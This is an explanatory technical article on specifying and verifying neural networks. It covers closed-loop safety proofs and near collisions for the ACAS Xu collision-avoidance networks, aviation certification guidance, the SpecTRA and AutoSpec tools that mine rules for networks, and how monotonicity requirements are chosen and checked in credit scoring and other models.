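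The search then starts from the near collisions and goes back in time, one second per step. This is backward reachability. For a set S of states and an advisory c, the possible states one second earlier are:

Pre(S, c) = { s : M_c s is in S, and the network returns c for the rounded s }

M_c is a matrix that moves both aircraft forward by one second while the drone turns as c requires. Bak and Tran invert this matrix to calculate the earlier positions exactly. They then discard every state in which the network would have issued a different advisory, and repeat the step on the rest. If no states remain, no path leads to that near collision. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

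With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the near collisions fill 1,267,200 cells:

4 positions × 11 drone speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 vertical cases

The two vertical cases are aircraft that stay at the same altitude and aircraft whose altitudes converge. The search usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting positions on the original networks, without rounding, and again found near collisions, four of which they describe in detail.

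| Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone had already left the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back into that path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The altitudes converged over 75 seconds, and the drone kept turning right in the last few seconds when it should have stopped |
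| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" late in a 159-second encounter |

In the second encounter, the intruder approached from behind and would have missed the drone if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the networks returned right turns, most of them weak, for almost a minute, until the aircraft were about 250 feet apart. In the third encounter, the closest approach that counts was 498.5 feet, barely inside the limit.

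Bak and Tran have a likely explanation for the fourth. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When an intruder passes directly behind the drone, the angle jumps from one end of this range to the other, although the intruder's real position hardly changes. The advisory switched exactly when the angle jumped.

φ1 to φ4, the properties that Katz and colleagues tested on most of the networks, apply only when the drone flies at 980 feet per second or faster. None of them covers any moment of these four encounters. Nor do the known violations explain the collisions. φ2 concerns drones at 1,145 feet per second or more, and φ8 concerns a network that runs only when the aircraft have far longer than 75 seconds before losing vertical separation. Retraining the networks to satisfy both would not necessarily have changed a single advisory in the four encounters.

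### How common are the collisions?

Bak and Tran also ran ordinary simulations, drawing the starting conditions uniformly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 17 near collisions on average, about one in 88,000. When the altitudes converged, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none. The developers had also used 1.5 million simulated encounters when they originally evaluated the networks.

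These figures are not accident rates, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. However, the backward search found a near collision that random testing missed, with the drone flying at 882 feet per second. In 150 million random simulations at equal altitude, the fastest drone in any near collision was flying at 452 feet per second.

Most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried a narrower range of drone speeds. Using a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second against intruders of any speed in the operating range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The attempt failed for drones flying at 950 to 1,000 feet per second and led to the third encounter in the table. The proved speeds are higher than an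 airliner's cruising speed, so the result has little practical use for drones.

The proof also holds only for the rounded system. Manufacturers could install that version, which Bak and Tran suggest could suit certification because it behaves like a large lookup table. The collisions, by contrast, do occur with the original networks. Bak and Tran did not rerun those scenarios with the original lookup table, so it is unclear whether compressing the table into networks caused the collisions. The table was designed to balance the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, so aircraft following a perfect copy of it might collide too.

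### Following the aircraft forwards

A proof can also start with the aircraft far apart and work forwards in time. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for two open-source systems they built based on early ACAS X designs: HorizontalCAS, which issues turns, and VerticalCAS, which issues climbs and descents. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a network verifier to find every advisory that could occur in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

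This calculation includes more possibilities than can happen. If it finds no near collision, the system with its actual, unrounded networks is safe under the assumed dynamics. Any near collision it does find may exist only in the approximation.

With the drone at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the proof guaranteed that the HorizontalCAS networks would keep the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof took 227 processor hours, mostly to analyse the networks in 74 million cells. For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. But when the HorizontalCAS analysis allowed the aircraft to deviate slightly from the assumed turn rates, it no longer ruled out near collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer regained some margin by training new networks that alert more often.

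VerticalCAS shows most clearly that safety also depends on the rest of the system. Julian and Kochenderfer proved its networks safe against an intruder in level flight when the pilot responds at once. When the pilot could take three seconds to respond, their analysis reached many near collisions. If the system advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, the aircraft may pass above the intruder, and the network then reverses its advice. A rule outside the networks that prevents a second reversal fixed this, so the safety result changed twice although the networks, and every property they satisfied, stayed the same.

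Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied the forward approach to five of the original ACAS Xu networks, the ones that handle aircraft at the same altitude. They tracked the aircraft continuously instead of once a second. To keep the problem manageable, they fixed the drone's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, and had the drone first detect the intruder at 8,000 feet. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells. In about 12 days of computing, they proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states.

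The other 9.7% are undecided, since this method cannot confirm a collision either. The hardest cases were intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, where the proof covered only about 75% of starting states. Intruders dead ahead, which φ3 addresses, were easier. Someone choosing component properties by intuition might concentrate on these head-on encounters rather than the harder cases.

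### Deriving a property from the dynamics

Like the Berkeley researchers in 2016, Clavière and colleagues advise verifying the system directly instead of specifying the network. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues had already tried to derive a specification for the VerticalCAS networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They started from the aircraft's possible movements and worked out which advisories are still acceptable in each situation.

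They call an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it until the next advisory is due and still avoid a collision afterwards, by then either climbing or descending as hard as the system allows. The requirement on the network is:

for every state s: if some advisory is safeable in s, the network returns a safeable advisory in s

Like φ3, this property restricts one execution at a time, but the definition of "safeable" already accounts for the aircraft's movements and the option of a later correction. If an encounter begins in a state with a safeable advisory and the network returns one, the next state has a safeable advisory too. The same holds at every later step, so a collision never happens. A property of a single execution can therefore guarantee safety over a whole flight if it is derived from the dynamics.

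The networks failed this test. Julian and colleagues divided it into 42,032 queries for Reluplex, which took 11 hours and produced 3,957 counterexamples. Some pointed to real problems, such as a network that returned "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent. Many others arose because the requirement was so strict. In some encounters, the region where a climb is unacceptable touches the region where a descent is unacceptable at a single point. To satisfy the requirement, the network would have to switch from one advisory to the other at exactly that point, and a trained approximation will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, but had not yet shown that this relaxed version still guarantees safety.

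Julian and colleagues also derived the requirement from cautious assumptions, which made it stricter than necessary for safety. For instance, they assumed that an intruder, once close, might stay close indefinitely, because the networks do not receive the horizontal closing speed. A network could therefore violate the requirement without causing a collision.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks vertical collision-avoidance networks against an envelope of allowed actions that earlier research had proved safe for the aircraft's dynamics. In level flight, the networks that follow a "do not climb" or "do not descend" advisory each passed in about 20 minutes. Elsewhere, the study found an unsafe advisory, in which a network's output called for a strengthened descent immediately after a climb advisory. There appear to be no closed-loop results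 from 2025 or 2026 on the original 45 ACAS Xu networks, even though the competition still uses them every year.

### Insufficient or unnecessary?

The collisions show that a network can satisfy its component properties and the system can still fail, so those properties are insufficient. That doesn't make them unnecessary, which would mean that engineers can make and verify a safe system without them.

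The ten published properties for ACAS Xu do not guarantee that the system is safe. One collision that none of them rules out is enough to show this, and Bak and Tran's second encounter is a particularly clear example because the drone would have been safe without the system.

The evidence that component properties are unnecessary comes from the proofs by Bak and Tran and by Clavière and colleagues, which used none of the ten properties, because no number of collisions could show this. But the networks in these proofs were small, with five inputs, and Clavière and colleagues still needed 12 days to cover 90.3% of the starting states at one pair of speeds. Bak and Tran's grid would be infeasible for a camera image made up of 1.8 million numbers.

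Individual properties can be unnecessary. Katz and colleagues, for example, accepted 35 networks that violated φ2. Other properties are useful without guaranteeing safety, as when checking φ8 confirmed a fault that called for retraining. Bak and Tran's fourth encounter suggests a new property: the network should return the same advisory whether the intruder's direction is given as −180 or 180 degrees. Analysing the whole system revealed this requirement, but an engineer could now check it on the network alone.

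## What are component specifications still needed for?

Meeting a requirement such as the one about −180 and 180 degrees would not make the aircraft safe, but failing to meet it would show that the problem is in the network. Many everyday engineering tasks need modest specifications of this kind, because a result about the whole system comes too late or reveals too little about the network.

### Jobs that a system-level result cannot do

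Developers still need component specifications to test a network before the rest of the system exists. Hu and colleagues, for example, did not need a car or a controller to test image classifiers against their frost requirement.

A component specification also divides responsibility between companies. Suppose a supplier promises that its camera module locates pedestrians to within 50 cm at distances up to 40 metres. If a car hits someone and the recordings show an error of 30 cm, the supplier has kept its promise, and the carmaker has to examine its controller, its brakes or the 50 cm tolerance it chose. If the contract required only that the car hit nobody, the supplier would also be responsible for failures of brakes it did not make.

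A lorry manufacturer that wants to reuse the module can compare the 40 metres with the distance a lorry needs to stop. The car's safety record would be little help, because a lorry takes longer to brake. Even the module's figures apply to the lorry only if its camera has a similar view and it drives in similar conditions.

After a failure, a component specification helps engineers find the faulty part. For example, it could help determine whether the ACAS Xu near collisions came from the lookup table or from the networks that imitate it. The specification could require each network to return the same advisory as the table. If the networks met this requirement throughout an encounter that led to a near collision, the fault would lie in the table.

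Component-level specifications also make training easier by giving the network a target. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, were trained to imitate the lookup table's scores. If engineers know only that a near collision happened after 159 seconds, they cannot tell which of the 159 advisories to change. A component-level target is not always necessary, though, because engineers can use reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

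Finally, a manufacturer that retrains a network needs a quick way to re-check it. The competition's ACAS Xu tasks take at most six hours in total, while Clavière and colleagues needed 12 days to check whole encounters. If the retrained network fails even one task, the manufacturer could reject the update early.

### From vehicle hazards to network requirements

Car safety standards start from the vehicle. Under ISO 26262, engineers list how a vehicle function could cause harm. They grade each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could regain control, then write a safety goal for it. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system that overlooks a pedestrian in unusual clothing. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

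In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) report that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks. They find the fullest guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, which recommends measures such as robustness tests and redundancy, but conclude that existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

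In a hazard analysis for a self-driving car's perception network, one hazard is that the network is too slow, so the car may brake too late and the driver cannot take over in time. The safety goal is to deliver perception results within the deadlines that safety requires, which becomes a component specification once someone states the deadlines in milliseconds. The goal for poor generalisation is much harder to turn into a component specification because it requires reliable detection in varied scenarios that the network has never encountered, which no finite set of tests can establish. The analysis explains why each property matters but does not set the numbers, as *The missing link* also found with the 50 cm limit for locating pedestrians.

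In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) come closer to a numerical specification. They consider a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving. They break this hazard down with a fault tree, a diagram that joins possible causes with "and" and "or". One cause is that the object detector misses a pedestrian. They link this cause to conditions that affect detection, including rain, fog, light, the sun's angle and the car's speed, and divide most of these into measurable ranges. For instance, the densest category of fog means visibility below 60 metres.

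In a specification of the form "if P then Q", these ranges help define P, the conditions in which the detector has to work, but not Q, how well it has to work.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then adjust the boundaries automatically, using rules that a program learned from simulated drives. Some of these rules are inconsistent. At 60 km/h in light rain, one rule places the car within its permitted conditions and another places it outside them. In heavier rain, one rule permits that speed when visibility is 2 km, but another forbids it when visibility is 3 km. An engineer would need to review such rules before using them as requirements.

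### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on "learning assurance". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that developers must find and correct errors in the training process so that the learned component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. They must also test the component on separate data that reflect real operation, and give numerical bounds on how well it performs on new inputs.

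Some of the guidance serves the everyday jobs described above. Developers must document how they got from raw data to the installed network, which helps engineers trace a fault to its cause. A manufacturer that changes the hardware or software the network runs on must work out which parts of the assessment to repeat, because earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) concedes that developers may struggle to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by deriving its requirements from those of the system. It still expects them to define requirements and to provide evidence with "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment". In 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* concluded from the same difficulty that component specifications may be unnecessary. EASA instead keeps the component's requirements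 and asks for further evidence about its data and training.

EASA has not yet turned this guidance into final rules. It published its first formal proposal on 10 November 2025. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its technical guidance in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

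Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it will treat one or more networks, along with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Developers set requirements for the aircraft system, then show that the constituent meets its share of them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) illustrates one such step for collision avoidance. It derives a learned part's operating conditions from a description of how the whole system will be used.

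The draft standard limits how much can depend on a learned component. Aviation standards grade equipment from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft excludes anything graded A or B, and any network that continues to learn in service. The presentation also equates safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds. Like the ACAS Xu properties, these thresholds protect the aircraft only if someone has derived them from what the aircraft must do.

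In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists the standard as under development.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a tool from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Its small neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing. The tool is graded D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of its training data, and test results showing that it met its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations.

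### SpecTRA: rules from a trusted algorithm

Many networks replace an older algorithm, as the Collins network did. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SpecTRA, a tool that produces component specifications for such networks by applying specification mining to older algorithms that engineers already trust.

One example is Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of streamed video. Before downloading each four-second chunk, it picks one of six bitrates: 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 or 4,300 kilobits per second. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes longer to download, and playback stops if the buffer of downloaded video runs out. Two older algorithms do the same job. One relies mainly on how full the buffer is, and the other, model predictive control, plans several chunks ahead.

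SpecTRA turns their behaviour into rules in five steps:

1. Chaudhary and colleagues run both algorithms on 128 recordings of network conditions and log about 78,000 decisions. For each decision, they keep the length of the buffer and the last three download times.
2. SpecTRA divides the range of each of these four inputs into 100 equal parts, which cuts the space of possible situations into small boxes. It keeps the boxes in which both algorithms made enough decisions.
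3. In each box, it pools the bitrates that either algorithm chose. If all six occur, it discards the box, because the algorithms rule nothing out there.
4. It groups neighbouring boxes whose pooled bitrates all fit within a set of at most five. Each group must contain at least 1% of the remaining boxes.
5. It draws the smallest rectangular region that encloses each group. The region becomes P, and the group's pooled bitrates become Q.

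This takes less than 30 seconds and produces 30 rules for Pensieve. One of them is:

buffer of 4.0–5.0 s, and last three downloads of 2.8–6.6 s, 2.8–6.6 s and 5.4–9.2 s ⇒ bitrate of 300 or 750 kbps

The rule makes sense, because the viewer has little more than one chunk in reserve and downloads are slow.

Chaudhary and colleagues checked three sizes of Pensieve with a network verifier, allowing ten minutes per rule. The small network violated 20 of the 30 rules, the medium one 22 and the large one 28. The verifier proved that the networks satisfied only five, two and one of the rules respectively, and it timed out on the rest. One violation looks like a real fault. With a single chunk in the buffer and a slow previous download, the large network chose 4,300 kbps, which could interrupt playback, while the older buffer-based algorithm chose 300 kbps.

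Other violations are harder to judge. Chaudhary and colleagues also measured how often the rules applied to logged decisions, and how often those decisions obeyed them. These are the results on test data:

| Whose decisions | Decisions covered by the rules | Covered decisions that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm | 96% | 100% |
| Model predictive control | 59% | 87% |
| Pensieve (three sizes) | 13–26% | 97–99% |
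| BBR | 74% | 81% |
| Cubic | 79% | 79% |
| Aurora (three versions) | 96–100% | 100% |

Model predictive control, one of the two algorithms the video rules are based on, violated those rules in 13% of the cases they covered. Every version of Pensieve violated them less often. A violation by itself is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Pensieve could satisfy the rules in nearly all its logged decisions and still fail most of the formal checks, because a proof has to cover every point in a region, including combinations of inputs that may never occur in practice.

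Aurora is a neural network for congestion control, which means deciding how fast a computer should send data over a shared network. BBR and Cubic are older algorithms for the same task. SpecTRA found a single rule for Aurora, which forbids only leaving the sending rate unchanged over a wide range of conditions. BBR and Cubic themselves left it unchanged in about a fifth of the decisions the rule covered. The fifth step can cause such errors because the rectangle around a group may also enclose boxes that are not in the group.

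The rule also misses a fault that earlier researchers had found in Aurora. In excellent conditions, Aurora could keep lowering its rate until it reached the minimum. The rule permits this because each step changes the rate. The verifier could neither prove nor refute the rule for any version of Aurora within ten minutes.

Some of the video rules appear to reflect what the older algorithms happened to do. One covers a slightly wider range of conditions than the example above and allows 300, 750, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps, but not 1,850. It is hard to see why 1,850 would be wrong when 1,200 and 2,850 are acceptable. Other researchers had earlier noticed that Pensieve systematically avoided 1,200 and 2,850 kbps. They treated this as a defect, and performance improved when they restored the two bitrates.

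Chaudhary and colleagues describe their rules as guidance, not strict requirements. A network is supposed to outperform the algorithm it replaces, so it must sometimes behave differently. Their rules cover far more situations than earlier hand-written ones, which applied to only 1% of test decisions made by the buffer-based algorithm and 7% of those made by model predictive control. But to make this comparison, Chaudhary and colleagues had to convert the hand-written rules, which concerned behaviour over time, into rules about single decisions.

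### AutoSpec: rules from labelled data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) starts from labelled data rather than an older algorithm. One example is records of network traffic marked as harmless or as a particular kind of attack.

AutoSpec first trains a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of tests, such as whether the third input is above 0.7. The tests are chosen to group cases with similar labels or values. Each path through the tree defines a rectangular region of inputs, which becomes P. For a classification task, Q is the most common label in the region. For a numerical task, Q is the range within one standard deviation of the region's average, and AutoSpec discards the rule if this range is too wide to be useful.

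Jin and colleagues score the rules on held-out data. Precision is the share of covered cases in which the correct answer obeys the rules. Recall falls when cases lie outside every rule. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. Jin and colleagues compare AutoSpec with two simpler methods. One divides the input space into an even grid, and the other clusters similar inputs without looking at the answers.

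| Task | Inputs | AutoSpec's precision | AutoSpec's F1 | Best simpler method's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial spiral pattern | 2 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 96.9% (grid) |
| Predicting data rates at a mobile base station | 4 | 71.9% | 83.6% | 87.2% (grid) |
| Detecting network attacks | 78 | 99.96% | 99.98% | 93.7% (clustering) |
| Identifying radio beams | 4,096 | 43.2% | 60.4% | 16.7% (clustering) |

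Jin and colleagues report an average improvement of 68% over the next-best method. Almost all of it comes from the radio-beam task, where clustering did very badly. On the data-rate task, the simple grid did better than AutoSpec.

People also wrote rules for that task, such as "if the last four values rose steadily, the next will continue the trend". These rules had an F1 score of only 54.2%, because they covered about two-fifths of the cases. But their precision was 89.6%, compared with 71.9% for AutoSpec's rules. Precision matters more for a specification than the F1 score suggests, because a wrong rule marks correct behaviour as a violation, whereas a missing rule leaves some behaviour unchecked. A network that predicted every data rate perfectly would violate AutoSpec's rules in 28% of the cases they cover.

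AutoSpec also attaches a statistical guarantee to each rule. For N examples and a chosen error probability δ, it is:

true accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points, so an observed accuracy of 97% guarantees at least 96.45% with 95% confidence. However, Jin and colleagues count a rule's errors as a share of all examples, including those to which the rule does not apply. A rule that covers 50 of the 50,000 examples and is wrong on all of them therefore has an accuracy of 99.9%. This helps explain why every AutoSpec rule for radio beams passed their test of the guarantee, although the rules were wrong in 57% of the cases they covered. The formula is also valid only if the rule was chosen before anyone saw the examples, but AutoSpec uses the same examples to create and certify the rule.

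Component specifications can still expose odd behaviour. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to predict data rates and checked it against specifications of this kind. In one counterexample, the past values rose steadily but the network predicted a sharp fall. An engineer would want to investigate that whether or not the specification is a sound requirement.

Neither method appears to have seen much use beyond its original examples. A later version of *AutoSpec* discusses SpecTRA and objects that new tasks may have no older algorithm to learn from, but it does not compare the two methods experimentally.

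Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their rules and guarantees may fail when real inputs differ from the training data. In the attack-detection task, for example, the data come from 2017 and have nine labels, one for harmless traffic and the rest for known kinds of attack. A decision tree divides up the entire input space, so a new kind of attack would still fall into one of its regions. If most of the recorded traffic in that region was harmless, the rule would require the network to label the attack as harmless, and a network that flagged it as an attack would violate its specification.

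## When is monotonicity a meaningful requirement?

People can usually give a reason for requiring monotonicity before looking at any data. A lender can explain why a higher income should not hurt an applicant, and an engineer can explain why an aircraft that lands faster needs more runway. By contrast, rules that a program infers from old data can require a wrong answer, for example when a new kind of network attack appears. Monotonicity is a meaningful requirement only where the reason for it holds, which depends on what the inputs are and how the rest of the system uses the output.

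### Orders on inputs and outputs

Seshia and colleagues define monotonicity with two orders, one on the inputs and one on the outputs:

for all x₁, x₂:  x₁ ⪯ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ⪯ f(x₂)

The sign ⪯ means "ranks no higher than". In a loan decision, a refusal ranks below an approval. The order on the inputs is usually partial, meaning some pairs have no ranking. If one applicant earns more and another has a better credit score, neither ranks above the other, so the requirement does not apply to that pair.

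Many inputs, such as the purpose of a loan, have no natural direction at all. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore split the input into a part u that has a direction and a remainder r that does not. The network is partially monotonic if:

for all u ≤ u′ and all r:  f(u, r) ≤ f(u′, r)

Here u ≤ u′ means that each number in u is less than or equal to its counterpart in u′. The remainder r is the same on both sides, which is what "all else equal" means in the requirement.

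Violations are hard to spot because several numbers in u may change at once. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The predicted risk should not fall when a person has more convictions in any of four categories. For one person, the predicted risk looked correct when graphed against each category separately. Yet the network gave a higher risk to a hypothetical person who had the same number of convictions or fewer in every category and was otherwise identical.

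### More income, all else equal

Suppose that a network gives each loan application a score from 0 to 1, and the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more. The network receives three numbers:

| Applicant | Annual income | Annual debt payments | Years in current job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 40,000 | 12,000 | 5 |
| Ana | 50,000 | 12,000 | 5 |
| Carl | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5 |

Ana earns more than Ben, and their loan applications are otherwise identical. If the network scores Ben 0.55 and Ana 0.45, it violates monotonicity in income. We can detect this without knowing whether either of them would repay the loan. Carl also earns more than Ben but has larger debts, so monotonicity in income allows either man to score higher.

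Suppose the bank adds the ratio of debt payments to income as a fourth input. Ben's ratio is 30% and Ana's is 24%, so they no longer differ in income alone, and the requirement no longer covers them. Instead, it compares Ben with somebody who earns 50,000, pays 12,000 and has a ratio of 30%, which is impossible because 12,000 is 24% of 50,000. A verifier could report this impossible applicant as a counterexample, while a network that wrongly refuses Ana could pass.

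Liu and colleagues use loan data that contain both income and this ratio. They require that the predicted risk of default not rise with income or fall with the ratio. Constraining both inputs protects Ana, because she has a higher income and a lower ratio than Ben. The requirement still covers impossible applicants, so it restricts the network more than the bank needs. The bank could avoid this by dropping the ratio and constraining income and debt payments instead.

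A higher income can also count against an applicant. If the loan belongs to a subsidised scheme for people who earn less than 45,000, the bank should approve Ben and refuse Ana, and a network that is monotone in income cannot do both. The bank could apply the income limit as a separate rule and use the network only to assess the risk of default. Monotonicity in income would then make sense for the network but not for the whole scheme.

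### Reasons for a direction

Fairness is one reason to choose a direction for monotonicity. Liu and colleagues give the example of a university that unfairly admits one student over another who has a higher score and is otherwise identical.

Regulation is another reason to require monotonicity. Supervisors expect banks' risk models to be conceptually sound and explainable, and lenders usually meet this expectation by ensuring that more debt never lowers the predicted risk. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, calls the constraint "normative rather than statistical". A model that violates it is inadmissible however well it predicts, even if it satisfies the constraint on average.

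Such a strict rule excludes some useful information. Suppose a borrower owed 100 one month and 900 the next. If the first balance had also been 900, the borrower would have owed more, but the balance would not have varied. A score that treated variation as a sign of risk could therefore fall when debt rises. Tan keeps variation out of the monotone score for this reason, although it helps predict default.

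Physics can determine whether an output should rise or fall with an input, without any judgement about fairness. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) examines a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The method calculates upper and lower bounds on the share of the input space in which monotonicity fails. These bounds are more informative than simply finding that the network is not monotonic, but a small share of the input space could still contain a large share of real landings.

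Even when there is a good reason for the direction, requiring the network to be monotone is not enough if later stages of the system don't preserve monotonicity. If the bank approves every score of 0.5 or more, a higher score cannot hurt an applicant, so a monotone network gives monotone decisions. But suppose the bank also sends every score above 0.95 to its fraud investigators. A pay rise that lifts Ana's score from 0.94 to 0.96 would then delay her loan, even though the network meets its requirement. Tan's guarantee also requires every later stage to be monotone, and Tan warns that a later stage cannot repair an earlier violation.

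### Why pixels have no useful order

A greyscale picture is a list of brightness values, so one could rank picture A above picture B if every pixel in A is at least as bright as the same pixel in B. A plain white picture would then rank above all others. If a pedestrian detector were monotone in this order and detected a pedestrian in even one picture, it would have to detect one in the plain white picture too. Reversing the order for some pixels would only put a different meaningless picture at the top.

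A brighter pixel is not evidence for or against a pedestrian, because a pedestrian in a dark coat makes pixels darker against snow, and one in a white coat makes them brighter at night.

Liu and colleagues trained a network to estimate the chance of chest disease from an X-ray and four other values. They require the estimate to be monotonic only in the patient's age and the number of follow-up examinations, leaving the pixels unconstrained. They also trained a network to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart, requiring the score for each digit to rise with the activation of one internal neuron and fall with that of another. This made the network's decisions easier to interpret, but it did not define an order on images, because training still determined what made each neuron respond.

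### Checking the requirement

To compare two inputs at once, Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, build a larger network that contains two copies of the original. For the loan example, it would work as follows:

1. The larger network takes two incomes and one shared set of values for everything else.
2. A few added neurons sort the two incomes.
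3. One copy of the loan network scores the lower income, and the other copy scores the higher income, both with the shared values.
4. A final neuron subtracts the lower earner's score from the higher earner's.

An existing tool then only has to prove that the final number is never negative. For Ben and Ana, it is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so this pair is a counterexample.

Monotonicity in income must be defined over pairs of applicants whose other inputs are equal. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity lets those other inputs differ. Taken literally, it would mean that the network's score could depend only on income. Two applicants with the same income could be compared in either order, so they would have to receive the same score, whatever their debts.

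Liu and colleagues need only one copy, because they check the network's slope. A network is monotone in an input if its output never slopes downwards as that input rises. Their networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. The slope therefore depends only on which neurons are switched on. Here is a network with two of them:

f(x) = 2 · max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

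The slope is 0 when x is below 0, 2 when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. It is never negative, so the network is monotone even though one of its weights is negative.

For a larger network, an optimisation program searches for the lowest slope that any permitted input can produce. If this is zero or more, the network is monotone. With 100 neurons in the first of two layers, the search took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Finding the exact lowest slope becomes impractical when around 1,000 neurons can switch on or off, but a search that stops early can still return a valid lower bound.

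For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues divide the layers into pairs and check each pair separately. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network. But a network can be monotone even if some of its pairs are not, because two decreasing stages in a row produce an increasing result. They therefore train each pair to be monotone, so that the test does not reject a monotone network.

### Building it in

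Engineers can also design a network so that it cannot violate the requirement. The simplest way is to allow no negative weights. With ReLU neurons, the slope then can't decrease as an input grows. A bank could not use such a network to express the idea that an extra 1,000 of income matters more to somebody who earns 20,000 than to somebody who earns 200,000. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) reports that basic networks of this kind did poorly on most of the public data sets tested. Tan keeps the non-negative weights but removes the restriction by using neurons with an S-shaped response.

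Deep lattice networks use small tables, called lattices, that store values at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. A lattice is monotone in an input if its stored values never decrease as that input increases, so the training program only has to keep those values in order.

Certified monotonic networks, the method of Liu and colleagues, have no special structure. During training, a penalty discourages downward slopes at 1,024 points, chosen at random at each step. The slope check then tests the trained network. If the network fails, the program multiplies the penalty by ten and trains the network again.

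A more recent design learns a curve for every connection instead of a single weight, and guarantees monotonicity whatever values training produces. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tested it on data sets that Liu and colleagues had also used. The percentages are shares of correct predictions:

| Task | Non-negative weights | Deep lattice network | Certified monotonic network | Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network |
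|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 67.3% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Loan default | 65.1% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Chest disease | 64.7% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 68.7% |

The first three columns of results come from Liu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, so small differences from the last column may reflect how each team prepared the data. The newest design is not always the best. In the 2026 comparison, a successor to the much older min-max network reached 70.1% on chest disease.

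### The price in accuracy

These results compare monotone networks with one another, so they do not reveal what the requirement itself costs. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured that cost for models that predict default or bankruptcy. The models combine many decision trees and are not neural networks. Koklev trained each model with and without the constraints and compared their AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter:

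price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

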